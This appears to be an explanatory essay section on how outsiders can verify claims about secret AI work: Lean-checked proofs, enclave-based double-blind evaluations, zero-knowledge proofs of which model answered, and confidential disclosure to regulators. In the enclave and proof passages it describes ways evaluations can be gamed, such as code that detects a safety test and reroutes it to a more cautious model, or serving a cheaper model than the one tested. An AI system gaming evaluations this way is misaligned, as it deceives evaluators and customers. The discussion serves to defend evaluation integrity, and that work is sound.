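The known cases may make secrecy look more harmful than it usually is, because people rarely bother to leak an arrangement that embarrasses nobody. But they may also leave out the worst harms, because companies and governments probably guard their most damaging secrets best.

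Gross could largely avoid this problem with the wartime patents because the government lifted nearly all the orders at once, whatever they covered. Fixed end dates would make similar studies of AI possible, but an AI company's NDA may have no end date. The US normally declassifies records of lasting historical value after 25 years, though agencies can exempt information whose release would harm the country's cryptography.

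## Ways to check a claim without publishing the method

Some claims are easy to check even when the method is secret, though most claims about AI are harder to test. Suppose a company says it can quickly factor very large numbers. A sceptic can multiply two large primes, give the company the product and ask for the primes back. If the company returns them, she has confirmed the claim without learning anything about the method. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps have demonstrated their cryptographic attacks this way in December 2026, but only by revealing which algorithm they had weakened.

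### Computer-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. It does for mathematics in general what Isabelle did for the seL4 kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive. The strictest check it describes has four steps:

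1. The outsider writes down the statement of the theorem herself.
2. A program called comparator processes the submitted proof in a sandbox, where malicious code can't harm her computer.
3. Outside the sandbox, comparator runs the proof through Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that applies the rules of logic.
4. Comparator confirms that the proof establishes her statement and not a similar one.

She still has to trust the kernel, the comparator and the sandbox, and she has to write the statement correctly. Suppose she wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, but writes "differ by at most 2". Every prime then counts as its own twin, so Lean will accept Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as a proof of her statement.

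In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies noticeably, then at least one input must have a noticeable effect on it. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. PSI published the proof and the code for checking it in Lean, a proof-checking program. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the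 proof but believed it, because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone through it.

A month later OpenAI used an unnamed internal model to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also match the ordinary sphere smoothly. The Lean proof provides a counterexample. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, counted 327,902 lines of Lean in the release. Before running Lean, the group searched those lines for unfinished steps and extra axioms and found none in the proof. The final statement takes a few lines, adapted from Lean's standard mathematics library. A sceptic has to check the definitions used in those lines, but not the ones that appear only inside the proof.

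OpenAI's six papers go further than the Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper and does not cover the claim that infinitely many such spheres exist. Morrison started a public project to formalise the lead paper's route, which uses ideas she helped to develop (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026).

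Lean confirms these theorems but doesn't show how developers built the models. It would accept the same files if a person had written them, so it can't show that an AI found the proof or that the search took three days. Aaronson learned of the PSI proof weeks before the announcement and still did not know how much PSI's system had contributed compared with Anthropic's model. Lean proofs also don't record failed attempts. The 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October did not include this conjecture. Aaronson assumed that the company had tried it, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

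Mathematicians can learn from a published proof, though often slowly. Four researchers wrote an exposition of PSI's proof almost at once. But Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody had yet understood any of OpenAI's 372 results, some of which came with Lean proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove one of them and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that researchers now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they write an explanation.

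### Secure enclaves

An outsider can confirm a model's exam score only by running the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe the difficulty as a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. If the evaluator sends her questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. Some developers promise to keep no records, but she can't verify this. The developer wants to be sure that she isn't misusing her access, and the obvious way to find out is to watch what she does.

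An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory. It can also sign a fingerprint of the software running inside, using a key that the manufacturer built in. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* proposes similar technology to protect users' data. For evaluations, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out a procedure that uses PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined:

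1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares her questions and the code for her test.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. The enclave supplies its signed fingerprint, which shows what software it is running.
4. Each side uploads its files.
5. Each side reviews and approves the code, and the test runs.

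Google tried this in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. Both sides therefore had real secrets to protect, unlike in a 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute that used only public material, although the Google model was a small one from 2025.

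The code review in the last step is needed because the programs inside the enclave handle both sides' secrets. The evaluator's code could copy pieces of the weights into her results, and the developer's code could detect a safety test and pass the questions to a more cautious model. Each side can look for such tricks by reading the other's code, but the code may be secret too. The program that runs a model can reveal its architecture, and the program that scores the answers reveals what the test rewards. The procedure therefore lets both sides black out parts of their code, though neither can then check the other's hidden parts for tricks.

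Restricting what leaves the enclave solves part of this problem. If the only output of a 1,000-question test is the number of correct answers, that output carries about 10 bits of information. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains 112 billion bits, so the evaluator can't steal it through the score, whatever her code does. But she can't read the answers to find out why the model failed, and the restriction doesn't stop the developer from cheating through hidden code.

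Both sides must also trust the hardware. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an enclave moves the trust to the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets indirectly. The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, and whoever physically controls a machine is best placed to exploit any flaw in it.

Enclaves are mainly useful for confirming results, but they could also help evaluators judge a method. A program inside an enclave could compare a developer's training data with an evaluator's questions and report only the number of matches. The evaluator would have to trust that the developer had uploaded all of its training data.

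### Proving which model answered

A developer could pass a test with one model and then sell its customers a cheaper one. FlashProve, a system from 2026, addresses this with a cryptographic proof for each response. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. When a customer sends a prompt, the developer returns the response with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning that it reveals nothing else about the model.

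A short proof can cover billions of calculations because two different polynomials of degree at most *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The developer writes the whole calculation as a list of numbers that must satisfy certain equations, and encodes the list in polynomials. If any equation fails, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. If the checker tests a point chosen at random from 4*d* points, it misses the error at most a quarter of the time, and the chance that 20 such tests all miss it is less than one in a trillion. The developer has to commit to the list before it learns which points the checker will test.

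The proofs are slow to make and large, at about 18.8 megabytes per request according to *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system. The paper also says that FlashProve has a Lean proof that its protocol is sound, but that its developers have only tested the programs that implement it. Sable's own proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

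According to Song, generating a FlashProve proof takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as the model normally takes to read the prompt. A developer could save money by proving only a random sample of its responses, chosen after it has sent them. Proving one in a hundred would take about as much GPU time as reading every prompt a second time. If the developer had secretly used a cheaper model for 5 percent of its responses, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those responses 99.4 percent of the time.

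Song's more serious objection is that FlashProve does not cover the model customers use. Its proofs apply to a version that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial systems use rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers, especially in long texts, and when they do, an honest developer can't produce a proof. Song is proposing a replacement, so he has an interest in this criticism. His system checks random samples of the real calculation, but at its default settings a developer could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

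A proof of this kind confirms which model answered, but not how good the model is or how the developer trained it. It would help researchers repeat a study on a closed model. When GPT-4 became worse at recognising prime numbers in 2023, a change in a published fingerprint would have shown that the model or its hidden instructions had changed. Proving how a company trained a model would be far more expensive. If the cost ratio were the same as for FlashProve, a proof for a $100 million training run would cost over $7 billion.

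### Disclosure in confidence

Judging a method usually requires someone to read the developer's records. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect developers to resist losing some control over the evaluation. Most evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

A regulator with legal powers is better placed to check a claim. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models. A parliament can also ask for documents in confidence, as in the British committee's correspondence with Anthropic. In either case, the developer hands over the full records, technical staff study them, and the public body publishes its conclusions without the secret details.

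The public body also has to keep the records secure. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal duty could seriously weaken the security of developers' models. The government may also have its own reasons to keep quiet, for example if it relies on the developer's models.

A developer can also let an evaluator say whether its redactions matter, as Anthropic did for METR's November assessment. This would be more informative if the evaluator addressed each redaction separately and said whether the removed material made the conclusion stronger or weaker. The developer could also publish a fingerprint of the full report, so that a regulator who obtained the report years later could check that nobody had altered it since.

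| Technique | Confirm | Replicate | Judge the method | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Theorems | The check, but not the AI's discovery | No | Mathematics, but not AI methods |
| Enclave | Test scores | No | A few questions, such as overlap with training data | No |
| Cryptographic proof of output | Which model answered | Helps to repeat studies of the same model | No | No |
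| Disclosure in confidence | Most claims, for the officials | Only if the officials have enough compute | Yes, for the officials | Only the officials |
| Statement about redactions | No | No | Shows readers how far they depend on the reviewer | No |

### A claim that research has doubled in speed

Suppose a developer says that its research has doubled in speed, and offers three models as evidence:

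| Model | Finished | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 100 |
| B | January 2026 | 112 |
| C | July 2026 | 124 |

The developer gained 12 points in the first twelve months and another 12 in the next six, so its pace went from one point a month to two.

Lean can't check this, because it isn't a mathematical statement. FlashProve could show that customers are getting model C, but that is irrelevant to the speed of research. An enclave would be much more useful, since an evaluator could confirm all three scores with private questions even if the developer had never released the models.

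The dates are harder to confirm. If the developer published a fingerprint of each model when it was finished, outsiders would know that the model existed by that date, but not whether it had existed earlier. Suppose model B was ready in October 2025 and the developer waited three months to publish its fingerprint. In that case, each 12-point gain took nine months, and the developer's research did not speed up. To rule this out, someone would have to read the training logs and interview the staff, which a regulator or an evaluator working inside the company could do.

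The same person could check the computing records to see whether model C was better only because the developer used far more compute to train it. But she could not tell from any record whether the two 12-point gains were equally large advances, which is the problem METR had with its benchmark index. Everyone else would have to trust her judgement on that, and she could not be sure that the developer had shown her all the logs.
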